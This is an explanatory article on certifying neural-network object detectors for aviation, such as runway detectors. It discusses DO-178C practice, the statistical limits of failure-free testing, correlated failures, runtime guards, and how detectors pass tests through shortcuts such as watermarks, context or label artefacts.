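# Certifying Learned Object Detectors by Understanding Their Internal Properties

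## What is a learned object detector, and what must be shown to certify one?

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a class label (such as "runway", "aircraft" or "pedestrian") and a confidence score. In a learned object detector, a neural network does this. Engineers choose the network's general structure, but the millions of numbers inside it, called weights, come from training. A training algorithm runs the network on images in which people have drawn the correct boxes. It then adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the network's output closer to those boxes, without anyone writing a rule for what a runway looks like.

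Certification is an authority's formal acceptance, based on evidence, that a system meets the safety requirements for its use. Aviation authorities have long certified software, but their methods rely on a person having written it line by line. Engineers and regulators disagree about what should replace those methods for a learned detector. One option is to measure the detector's performance, but some also want evidence about what the network has learned internally.

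A runway detector, for example, finds the runway in images from a camera in an aircraft's nose during the approach and marks it with a box that other software can use for guidance. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, uses this case to explain why current certification practice falls short. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean also developed guidelines around a runway detector.

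### From image to boxes

The camera image reaches the network as a grid of pixel values. The first part of the network, the backbone, turns these values into more abstract descriptions, layer by layer. In a convolutional network, each layer consists of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across the output of the previous layer and computes one number, called an activation, at each position. The activation is high where the local pattern fits the weights and usually zero where it does not. All the activations from one filter form a feature map. Deeper maps are coarser, but each activation in them depends on a larger region of the image. Early filters tend to respond to edges and corners, and later ones to more complex shapes. The activations of all the filters at one position form an activation vector, which most methods of looking inside a network use as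 their input.

Detectors differ in how they get from feature maps to boxes. Faster R-CNN (2015) uses two stages. In the first, a small sub-network places reference boxes of several sizes and shapes at every position of the feature map, scores each for whether it holds an object of any class, and passes on the few hundred with the highest scores as proposals. The second stage uses the patch of feature map under each proposal to give it a class and a score and to adjust the box's edges. YOLO ("You Only Look Once", also 2015) skips the proposal stage and predicts boxes and classes for the whole image in one pass, which makes it fast enough for live video.

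Both designs tend to produce several boxes for the same runway, so a step called non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

DETR (2020) uses queries instead. It still has a convolutional backbone, but feeds the output to a transformer, a network built on attention. In attention, each element takes a weighted average over the others, with weights computed afresh for each image. DETR also has a fixed set of learned vectors called queries, 100 in the original version. Each query collects information from across the image and produces either one box with a class or the label "no object". During training, a matching procedure pairs each true object with exactly one query, which discourages duplicates, so DETR does not need non-maximum suppression.

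### Scoring a detector

Engineers judge a detector's box by comparing it with the box a person drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true runway box is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size, 20 pixels too far right and 10 too low. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels. Together they cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,000 = 8,000, so the IoU is 0.5. A common rule counts a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so this one would just pass. Under a stricter threshold of 0.75, the same box would count as a false alarm and the runway as missed.

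Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance on a test set in one number. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. Suppose the test images contain four runways and the detector returns five boxes which, ranked by confidence, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision is 1 when the first and second runways are found, and 3/4 when the third is found, because one of the four boxes so far is wrong. The detector misses the fourth runway, which counts as 0. AP is the average over the four runways, (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. (Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve of precision against recall.) With several classes, mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of their APs.

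A requirement could set a minimum mAP. Gariel and colleagues, engineers at the aviation company Xwing, think no single statistic is enough, and they add limits on false alarms and misses in particular situations. Their example is a detector for other aircraft, which might be allowed to do worse in rare and less dangerous conditions but has to work when another aircraft is close. The runway detector also needs such limits, because an AP of 0.69 doesn't show whether a missed runway was a speck on the horizon or filled half the frame.

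### How conventional airborne software earns approval

The main guidance for airborne software is DO-178C. It was published in December 2011 with the same purpose as its predecessor, DO-178B (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate '78*). (Strictly speaking, software inside an aircraft is "qualified" rather than certified, but many authors use one word for both.) The amount of work required depends on how bad a failure would be. Analysts give each function an assurance level from E up to A, where A means that faulty software could contribute to a catastrophe.

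Engineers begin with written requirements, refine them into more detailed ones, and write code to meet them. They must then trace every requirement to code that implements it and every line of code to a requirement that justifies it. Testers also derive their tests from the requirements rather than the code, because a test written from the code would tend to accept whatever the code does.

Even a full set of such requirements-based tests cannot confirm that the code does nothing else. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) make this point in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a guide by NASA, industry and US aviation authority staff. For example, a programmer might leave in a branch that silences an alarm when a maintenance flag is set. If no requirement mentions the branch, the tests may never run it. Behaviour that no requirement calls for is an unintended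 function.

Coverage analysis exists largely to expose such leftovers. After the tests have run, a tool lists the code they never executed, and someone has to account for it. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software handbook, gives four possible explanations: a requirement is missing, a test is missing, the code is dead and nothing needs it, or the code is for another configuration of the system.

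At level A, the analysis covers individual logical conditions. Suppose an alarm must sound if the landing gear is up *or* the flaps are wrong. One test with only the gear up and another with everything in order will produce both outcomes, alarm and silence, but software that never checked the flaps would pass both. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) therefore requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which here takes a third test with only the flaps wrong. A decision with n inputs generally needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 36 inputs and 100 tests a second, trying every combination would take almost 22 years.

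Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites a 1999 industry survey in which 74% of respondents called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive. The official rationale quoted in the paper is that this work gives "a greater level of confidence", not proof, that the software contains no unintended functions.

### Where this breaks for learned weights

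The first difficulty is writing the requirements, because nobody can list every way a runway may look in all lighting and weather and with every camera defect. Vidot and colleagues describe using millions of images instead as a bet that the data will complete the specification. Engineers can still specify the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the runway detector, these might include certain airports, daylight, a minimum visibility, a range of approach angles and a given camera. Engineers then have to show that the images represent this domain properly, which is a statistical question rather than one of traceability.

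Tracing from the code back to the requirements also fails, though it can appear to succeed. The code that runs a network is short, mostly loops that multiply and add. Engineers can trace it to a requirement ("compute the network's output"), and a handful of images will execute nearly every line, so coverage would be close to 100%. That coverage would be nearly worthless as evidence that the network can detect runways, because the same code with different weights detects pedestrians. The weights determine what the network detects, and no one can point to a requirement that a particular weight implements.

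The origin of the weights can still be traced. Gariel and colleagues note that if training and inference are deterministic, the fixed model is determined by the training code, initial weights, training data and inference code. Their framework keeps versioned records of such components, so an auditor could establish which images the runway detector was trained on, though not what any given weight is for.

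All four of NASA's explanations concern code that no test reached. A convolutional network has no such code, since every filter runs on every image. If the runway detector also puts boxes around straight stretches of motorway, that is an unintended function, but there is no separate branch of code where an inspector could find it. Tests will reveal it only if they include images of motorways.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes three general properties to which the US Federal Aviation Administration has tried to reduce certification. The intended function must be the right one, the implementation must perform it correctly in foreseeable conditions, and any part of the implementation that the intended behaviour does not require must have no unacceptable effect on safety. Test images give fairly direct evidence of whether the detector finds runways.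 The third requirement is harder to meet, because the coverage analysis that helps with conventional software does not help with learned weights.

A safety case is one way to handle a technology that the guidance did not foresee. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Delseny and colleagues describe how railways already use safety cases, with an independent assessor examining the system and its safety case before approval. A report from the research institute SRI suggests that safety cases can, in principle, adapt to new techniques faster than guidelines can. For the runway detector, the top claim might be that guidance based on its boxes is acceptably safe within the ODD. Claims about the data, the miss rate and the monitoring in flight would support it, each with its own evidence. The safety case would also include a claim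 that the network does nothing harmful besides finding runways, but it is much less obvious what evidence should support that claim.

### Emergent properties

Networks acquire emergent properties, which are features or behaviours that arise in training although nobody specified or labelled them. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) looked for such features in AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers. Other researchers had fine-tuned the network to detect 20 classes of object, using boxes around whole objects such as bicycles, cars and horses, with no labels for their parts.

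The team treated each filter as a part detector. They drew a box wherever the filter's feature map peaked, used a small fitted model to adjust the box's position and size, and counted a hit if the IoU with the true part was at least 0.4. For bicycle wheels, the best single filter in the first layer reached an AP of about 14 out of 100. The best in the fourth layer reached 60, and a combination of 16 filters in the fifth did slightly better. Some filters responded to wheels on both cars and bicycles. The detector had therefore learned something like a wheel feature, presumably because wheels help it recognise bicycles.

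The example is imperfect because AlexNet had first learned to classify images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and "car wheel" is one of its thousand categories. But the network also learned to detect horse torsos (AP 72) and cat heads (AP 59), which are not ImageNet categories. A version trained from scratch on detection alone still averaged an AP of 18 across all the parts, compared with 24 for the pre-trained one.

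Only 34 of 105 parts passed an AP of 30, even though the researchers searched only inside the true object boxes, on images from the training set. Bicycle chainwheels and human feet were barely detected. The team also asked people to judge what the filters responded to, and for an average object class only 7% of filters matched a part. Even among the nine or so filters that contributed most to recognising a class, only 40% did.

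A feature can also be spread across several filters. *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (2015) starts from the hypothesis that groups of filters jointly represent parts such as wheels, and clusters activations to find those parts. If this is right, an inspector who checks filters one at a time will miss some of what the network has learned.

### Access and understanding

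Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) argue in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from the inspection company TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz, that neural networks are white boxes, although people often call them black boxes. A black box can be studied only through its inputs and outputs, whereas a developer can read every weight in a network, record every activation and reproduce every calculation exactly. They regard this access as a condition for certifying a network.

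They also grant that the number of operations makes the process as a whole very difficult, perhaps impossible, for a human to understand. So they disagree less than it seems with authors who do say "black box". Vidot and colleagues use the phrase to mean the loss of a humanly understandable link between input and output, which can occur even with complete access to the model. An engineer can print out all the weights of the runway detector and still not know whether it would draw a box around a motorway.

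Black-box evidence comes only from inputs and outputs, such as an AP on test images. Internal evidence comes from the activations or weights and concerns what the network has learned, such as a demonstration that a group of filters responds to runway edges. Someone with access to the activations or weights must still interpret them, and the interpretation can be wrong. Winter and colleagues note that people give tidy reasons for their decisions that need not be the real causes, and they expect that a machine's explanations could mislead in the same way. They would therefore not require a system to justify its decisions until there is a method to ensure that the explanation matches the actual chain of causes.

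## Can a detector be certified without understanding it?

An authority could certify a network on its performance alone, without interpreting it. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) propose this for a runway detector in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. "We choose not to open the AI black box," they write. They report that the work was already supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, where Gariel and colleagues wrote their earlier framework.

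### Reasons to leave the box closed

One reason to certify a detector without understanding it is that architectures change quickly. Faster R-CNN, YOLO and DETR appeared within about five years and work differently, and each applicant adapts a design to its own task. An authority that learned to interpret the filters in one detector might have to start again with the object queries in the next. A test of whether the detector finds the runway works for any architecture.

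The authority could instead allow only models simple enough for people to interpret. Durand and colleagues object that this would limit performance and so give up the safety improvements machine learning offers. They don't measure the loss, but the argument has some force, since passengers are better off with a detector that misses fewer runways in haze than with one an inspector can follow step by step. They think tools for explaining a trained network may help with debugging and investigating failures, but that certification doesn't need them because it evaluates the whole system's performance.

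Gariel and colleagues had already given a more basic reason by comparing radar and cameras as ways to detect other aircraft. A radar emits its own signal, and engineers can model each step of the detection from physics, so they can analyse the system from the bottom up. The signal's time of flight also gives the range, which makes it easier to separate a target from the background. Engineers have no practical model of how an aircraft will look to a camera in every kind of light and weather, so they train a network and analyse its performance statistically, from the top down. Examining the network's internals would not remove this difference, because much of the missing knowledge is about the outside world rather than the network.

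Durand and colleagues also compare their approach to hardware qualification. They argue that an applicant only strictly needs to trace the finished model (its architecture, settings and weights) and the dataset used to certify it. They recommend keeping records of the training data too, but consider them less critical.

The hardware analogy is limited because a detector's failures come from its design, not from wear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the usual methods for calculating hardware reliability ignore design faults. Those methods deal with parts that wear out or break at different times. Every aircraft in a fleet carries a network with the same weights, so all the copies fail on the same images. Testing a thousand copies on the same images therefore reveals no more than testing one.

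Engineers can also test a mechanical part under more stress than it will undergo in normal use and infer that it will withstand that use. Littlewood and Strigini note that this inference needs a known stress factor and behaviour that changes smoothly with it, and that software usually has neither. A detector does have some obvious stress factors, such as distance and fog, but Gariel and colleagues warn that a network's output can change suddenly between nearly identical images.

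### From test images to a failure probability

Durand and colleagues begin with a conventional hazard analysis of how each aircraft function could fail and how bad the result would be. In their illustrative version, losing the aircraft's heading is catastrophic and may happen at most once in a billion approaches (10⁻⁹). Failing to detect the runway is only a "major" failure, with a limit of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), because the detector doesn't fly the aircraft. Conventional software turns the detector's output into a position, checks it for consistency and compares it with other sources, such as satellite navigation and the airport's radio landing beam.

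They then verify the dataset, the model and the inference software in turn. For the dataset, a separate team holds back a certification set that the developers never see. All images from one landing go on the same side of the split, so the detector isn't tested on frames nearly identical to ones it trained on. The team also checks that the set covers the operational design domain. The developers deliberately train on all 65 airports that Xwing's cargo airline serves. They call this "healthy" overfitting because it covers every runway the detector should encounter in service.

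Like Gariel and colleagues, they verify the model by making training repeatable and keeping versioned records. Their detector is related to Faster R-CNN but also locates the runway's corners. On the validation images, it reached an average precision of 0.89 for boxes and 0.99 for corners, averaged over thresholds from lenient to strict.

The inference stage concerns the version of the detector that runs on the aircraft's computer. Engineers may have rounded its weights or merged its layers to save time and memory, so they calculate the final performance figures on this version. They also use conventional methods to check its speed and look for execution errors.

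Engineers use simulation to find the failure probability. They describe the operational domain with a few parameters and state how likely each value is. In the paper's simplified example, the parameters are the angle of the glide path (usually close to 3 degrees) and the distance to the runway (up to 4 nautical miles). The failure probability is the share of this domain in which the detector fails, weighted by how likely the conditions are.

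Random sampling would waste most tests on easy conditions, so the team uses an algorithm called Bayesian safety validation. It tests the detector on a simulated image, records success or failure, and fits a fast statistical model, the surrogate, that predicts the result everywhere else in the domain. The algorithm then uses the surrogate to choose the next test and repeats the process. Once the surrogate has located the boundary between success and failure, the algorithm can estimate the total probability of failure without rendering an image for every condition.

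Durand and colleagues stopped the algorithm early, after 33 iterations, to show what an applicant might do with a bad result. The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the limit. They suggest the applicant could switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which would meet the requirement in their example. The applicant could also describe the failure region to the developers in general terms, without handing over the test images, or repeat some of the simulated tests in real flights to check the simulator.

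Unlike an average precision, this gives an authority a number to compare with the hazard analysis. But, as with test images, the number covers only the variations that someone thought to include, even in a fuller version of the domain with parameters such as roll angle, location and time of day.

The failure probability per sampled position also differs from the failure probability per approach, because the example draws distances at random, while a real approach passes through all of them. If the detector always failed beyond 3 nautical miles, it would fail at only about 4% of the positions drawn from the paper's distribution, but it would fail at some point during every approach from 4 miles out.

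### How much failure-free testing can show

Engineers could avoid relying on a surrogate by flying many approaches and counting failures. Suppose they complete n independent approaches without a failure. If each approach fails with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. They can then say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/n.

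The table applies this to the limits in Durand and colleagues' hazard analysis. It assumes 400 approaches a week because Xwing's airline operated slightly more than 400 flights a week.

| Severity of failure | Limit per approach | Failure-free approaches needed | Time at 400 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major (runway not detected) | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 1.4 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1,400 years |
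| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 144,000 years |

The case for black-box certification is quite strong for the runway detector, provided the rest of the system keeps a missed runway from becoming a catastrophe. A small airline could collect the evidence in under two years. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n and the required number of approaches to roughly 47,000. The method is useless for a detector whose failure would directly cause a crash.

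Aviation usually states its strictest safety requirement as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. This is not absurdly cautious, since Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Demonstrating that a system meets the requirement at 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to accumulate.

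Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the early 1990s in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, a requirement ten times stricter. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years.

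Littlewood and Strigini imagine a Bayesian observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The observer's probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half, and the observer can be 95% sure of only the next 53. Someone who wants the median time to the next failure to be a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, must more or less believe that figure before testing starts.

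Such a belief needs a scientific basis, which evidence about a detector's internals could in principle help provide. But other kinds of indirect evidence have proved weak. For example, an applicant might argue that its development method has always worked before. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no prior opinion who has seen ten successes in ten projects should give the next project an 11/12 probability of success, which is far too low for a claim about catastrophic failures.

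Both papers were about conventional software, whose code engineers can read. The approval process for such software doesn't demonstrate 10⁻⁹ either. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall paraphrasing the older aviation guidance, DO-178B, as saying that a very low failure probability is required, that nobody can prove it in practice, and that therefore "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". A defender of black-box certification can fairly ask why a learned detector should face a standard of proof that ordinary software never met.

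Carefully reading and testing code provides a different kind of evidence from statistics. Littlewood and Strigini describe it as evidence that a program may be perfect, meaning that it contains no faults. A perfect program has a failure rate of zero, so no one needs to measure it. Nobody can make that argument for a detector with an average precision of 0.89. Its developers know that it makes errors, so they have to show how often and in what conditions. Statistical evidence is therefore more important for a learned detector than for conventional code, whatever else an authority requires.

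There is no fixed limit to what testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini complain that others have attributed such a limit to them, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They argued that each claim, at each level of confidence, requires a certain amount of testing, and someone must judge whether that amount is practical. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

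Faster computers shorten the testing. At ten images a second, 3 billion hours of video contain about 10¹⁴ images. A computing centre that could render and process a million images a second would finish in three and a half years. But Littlewood and Strigini observe that once simulated tests can be run quickly, other doubts limit the claim, such as whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers are completely trustworthy. For a detector, another doubt is whether simulated glare affects it the same way real glare does.

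Repairing the detector after each failure doesn't solve the problem. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units as engineers fixed faults, but this 3.6-fold improvement took almost 12 times as much testing. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause one. A fix can also introduce new faults, so engineers need another long failure-free run before they can trust the repaired system. Retraining a detector may change every weight, which makes it harder to argue that evidence from the old version still applies to the new one.

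### Why a thousand frames are not a thousand trials

The 3/n bound requires independent trials, but video frames are far from independent. If low sun hides the runway in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next, a fraction of a second later. A thousand correct frames from one clear afternoon are therefore little evidence that the detector works in other conditions.

The certification set of Durand and colleagues has 3,488 images, but they come from only nine flights. If the detector got every image right and the images were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.09%. If each flight were counted as a single trial instead, the bound would be 28%.

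The truth lies somewhere between these figures. A standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per flight and ρ is the correlation between two images from the same flight. With 388 images per flight and a correlation of just 0.1, the 3,488 images are worth about 88 independent ones, and the bound is 3.4%. Recording more frames on the same nine flights would barely improve this, whereas recording more flights would. (Durand and colleagues don't derive their failure probability from these images, and their policy of splitting the data by landing takes account of the same dependence.)

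Correlation between errors also affects how well the system tolerates them. Suppose the detector misses 1% of frames, and the tracking software loses the runway only after ten misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing any given ten frames is 10⁻²⁰. If they come in long runs, because fog covers the runway or a wet lens blurs it, the chance of missing ten consecutive frames could be close to 1%. A test report that gives only the share of missed frames doesn't show which case applies.

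### What a second detector adds

If one detector isn't reliable enough, engineers could install several and compare their outputs. Butler and Finelli calculate the failure probability for three programs that vote. Suppose each program fails on one input in a million, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong only if at least two fail on the same input, which has a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input a second, the system's failure probability over an hour is about 10⁻⁸, which would take thousands of years to demonstrate by testing. If the failures aren't independent, the hourly failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

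Experiments have not supported the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe a well-known experiment in which Knight and Leveson gave a million test inputs to 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that testing can easily miss this problem in more reliable systems. If two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, even if that rate is a thousand times higher than independence implies.

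Littlewood and Strigini explain why even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure suggests that the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

Suppose two runway detectors each miss 0.1% of runways in ordinary conditions and 50% when the sun is low. If the sun is low on 1% of approaches, each detector misses about 0.6% overall. Low sun alone makes both miss the same runway on 0.25% of approaches, or one in 400. If their misses were independent, both would miss only about once in 28,000 approaches. Adding the second detector therefore reduces the miss rate by a factor of 2.4, rather than the 167 that independence would give.

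This example is optimistic, because it assumes the detectors fail independently once the lighting is fixed. Real detectors often have more in common. Durand and colleagues' detector starts from a backbone trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and a second team might well start from the same weights. The teams might also buy labels from the same supplier and so train on the same mistakes. Pairing a camera with a satellite navigation receiver works better, since low sun doesn't affect the receiver.

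### Guarding a component that nobody understands

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that engineers need a near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, and that good test results are not enough. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, so they want systems to trust learned components as little as possible and to surround them with simpler components, called guards.

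A guard checks a component's output while the system is running and can reject it or trigger a safe response. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) treats the learned parts of a vehicle as "untrusted black boxes". Bloomfield and Rushby think that efforts to make the AI itself trustworthy typically provide little credible assurance. So they also don't rely on understanding its internals, though for nearly the opposite reason to Durand and colleagues, who think that performance is sufficient evidence for the learned component.

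In practice the two designs overlap. The landing system that Durand and colleagues describe includes a health monitor, which checks whether the detector's confidence is high enough, whether the corners form a plausible runway, whether it is the expected runway and whether the estimated position has suddenly jumped. Conventional code can make these checks, and engineers can certify that code in the usual way. If the detector puts a box around a motorway two miles from the airport, the monitor can reject the box without analysing the image. If the detector finds nothing where there should be a runway, the aircraft can abandon the approach and try again.

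This works because the monitor can use the runway's surveyed location and the aircraft's approximate position. If satellite navigation fails, the monitor becomes much less able to distinguish a runway from a motorway, just when the aircraft depends most on the camera.

Guarding a detector that looks for other aircraft or pedestrians is harder, because no map shows where they will be. When the detector returns no boxes, a guard can't check whether the sky is empty unless it has its own way of finding aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that perception is difficult without AI and that the guard may need to use it too. They ask for AI-based checkers that are diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor".

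It is hard to see how testing could demonstrate this. Suppose a detector misses one aircraft in 10,000 encounters, and the whole system may miss only one in 10 million. The guard may then miss at most one in 1,000 of the aircraft that the detector misses. Its performance on typical images doesn't count towards this requirement. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, testers need 3,000 independent encounters in which the detector fails, and the guard must succeed in all of them. At one detector failure per 10,000 encounters, finding them would require 30 million encounters. Testing the detector and guard together as a single black box would require the same number, so splitting the system in two saves no testing.

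Butler and Finelli argue more generally that without independence, engineers have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, and that rate must be as low as the rate they require of the whole system. A simulator could supply difficult encounters faster, but the result would depend on whether the simulated difficulties match real ones.

A guard can avoid some of this by relying on different physics. A radar can detect something ahead without recognising what it is, and engineers can analyse the radar from the bottom up, as Gariel and colleagues explain. But the aircraft must then carry the radar, and part of the appeal of cameras was that they could drastically reduce the size, weight and power of its sensors.

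If the guard has to be a second camera and a second network, its value depends on whether the two networks fail for the same reasons. Two runway detectors with different architectures might both rely on the white markings at the runway's end, in which case worn paint or snow could make both fail. No number of tests on clean, dry runways would reveal this shared weakness, but evidence about which features each network uses could, even if it fell far short of the near-complete understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby require.

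## Why can a detector pass its tests for the wrong reasons?

A test score counts right answers, which a detector can reach in more than one way. If every test image shows a runway with white markings and a grass border, a detector that relies on the markings and one that relies on the grass can agree on every image. They will differ only on images that have one cue without the other. Researchers call the grass a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the data but is not the object itself and can fail elsewhere.

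Suppose an applicant collects its runway images at coastal airports in the early morning, and 95% of them show a pale band of haze over the runway. Detector A has learned to find the runway's edges, while Detector B has mostly learned to find the haze and puts its box there. The test set comes from the same airports at the same time of day, so 950 of its 1,000 images contain the haze.

| Runways found | Hazy test images (950) | Clear test images (50) | Whole test set (1,000) | A clear day (1,000) |
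|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A (edges) | 893 | 47 | 940 | 940 |
| Detector B (haze) | 931 | 10 | 941 | 200 |

The applicant would have no reason to prefer A and might choose B because it found one more runway, but on a clear day B misses 800 out of 1,000 runways.

B's score of 94.1% is correct. If 95% of approaches in service were also hazy, B would find about 94% of runways. A statistical bound on its miss rate would hold too, because such bounds depend on how testers sample the images, not on how the detector works. The score becomes misleading when the airline adds inland airports, and even without them, B's misses would cluster on clear mornings.

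### The tag in the horse pictures

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 classes. The study compared two classifiers, which label a whole image and draw no boxes. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small patches of the image statistically and passes the result to a simple linear classifier. Their AP on horses was almost the same, at 81.6 out of 100 for the network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier.

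The team then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a model's output and gives each pixel a share of the score. It assigned most of the deep network's score to the horse and rider, but most of the Fisher vector classifier's score to the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag from one of these pictures, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture as a horse.

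The benchmark's test could not reveal this because the test pictures had the same watermarks, and nobody noticed the problem for almost a decade. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the organisers had gathered the images automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a watermark.

The deep network averaged 72 across the 20 classes and the Fisher vector classifier averaged 60, so a buyer comparing total scores would have chosen the deep network and avoided the tag problem by luck. But the Fisher vector classifier didn't score badly on the classes where it used a shortcut. It also did well on boats, which it recognised largely by the water below them. It predicted "aeroplane" for a picture of a shipwreck on land.

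### Objects in the wrong place

A detector can depend on an object's surroundings even though it has to draw a box around the object, because the region that a deep activation depends on is often larger than the object. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of some photographs and pasted them into others. In a photograph of a living room, a strong Faster R-CNN model sometimes missed a pasted elephant and in one position labelled it a chair. Moving the elephant also made the detector stop detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room.

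To see how common this was, Rosenfeld and colleagues slid pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. At about 21% of positions, the detections of the original objects changed substantially. Much of this came from the pasted object covering something, but the figure was still 4.5% where it covered nothing. They concede that the pasted object's sharp outline, which is unusual, may explain part of the effect.

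In the *ContextShift* benchmark, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) address that objection more thoroughly. They tested Faster R-CNN, a current YOLO model and three members of the DETR family on altered versions of COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. In one experiment, they took images containing a single labelled object and replaced the background with another natural scene. The number of missed objects rose by between 90% (Deformable DETR) and 227% (Faster R-CNN). These are relative increases, so a detector that had missed one object in 50 would miss about one in 15 after the largest increase.

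False alarms fell by a third or more. AP also fell less than one would expect from the rise in misses. Faster R-CNN had the largest rise in misses but kept 89% of its original AP on average across the backgrounds, so an applicant who checked only AP would badly underestimate the change.

The team also checked whether the detectors produced any candidate box in the right place, however low its confidence. On the backgrounds that least suited the object, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5%, while the confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only about 3%. Lowering the confidence threshold would therefore recover only some of the missing objects. Producing no box is the safer way to fail for a landing system, which can abandon the approach, but the more dangerous way for a pedestrian detector.

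The trends were the same across different methods of blending the object into its new background. Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted 36,335 objects in unaltered COCO photographs by how typical each object's class was for the scene. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical fifth than in the middle fifth. They also missed 8% to 23% more in the most typical fifth, although those objects should have been the easiest to find if context were simply a helpful cue. The team suggests that detectors learn a narrow range of lighting, scale and arrangement, and that pasted objects fall outside it. This doesn't really explain the results for unaltered photographs, where detectors might miss more objects in typical scenes just because those scenes are more crowded.

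Relying on context is sometimes reasonable. A runway four miles away covers few pixels, and a person would also look for the airport around it. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) reports that all ten image backbones it tested relied substantially on context when matching pictures of the same object, especially for small objects. It also explains that this reliance is hard to measure because masking out the background replaces it with a plain fill, which the network mixes into its description of the object.

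Shortcuts can also come from the labels. Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, trained five detectors of very different sizes to find six grape diseases. Their mean AP differed by only 1.5 points, about as much as expected from chance variation between training runs. Wang then ran a detector on 5,156 photographs of other crops, such as maize and tomato, that contained no grapes. It drew 12,221 boxes, all of them wrong, and labelled 66% of them mosaic virus, a disease that made up only 5% of the training boxes.

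The annotators had mostly drawn mosaic virus boxes around whole leaves and boxes for the other diseases around individual spots. Each box was reasonable on its own. When Wang shrank the mosaic virus boxes and retrained the detector, it drew 66% fewer false boxes on other crops. But redrawing the black rot boxes at whole-leaf size produced no false black rot boxes. Box size affected how strong the shortcut was, but something else, which Wang could not identify, determined which disease the detector reported.

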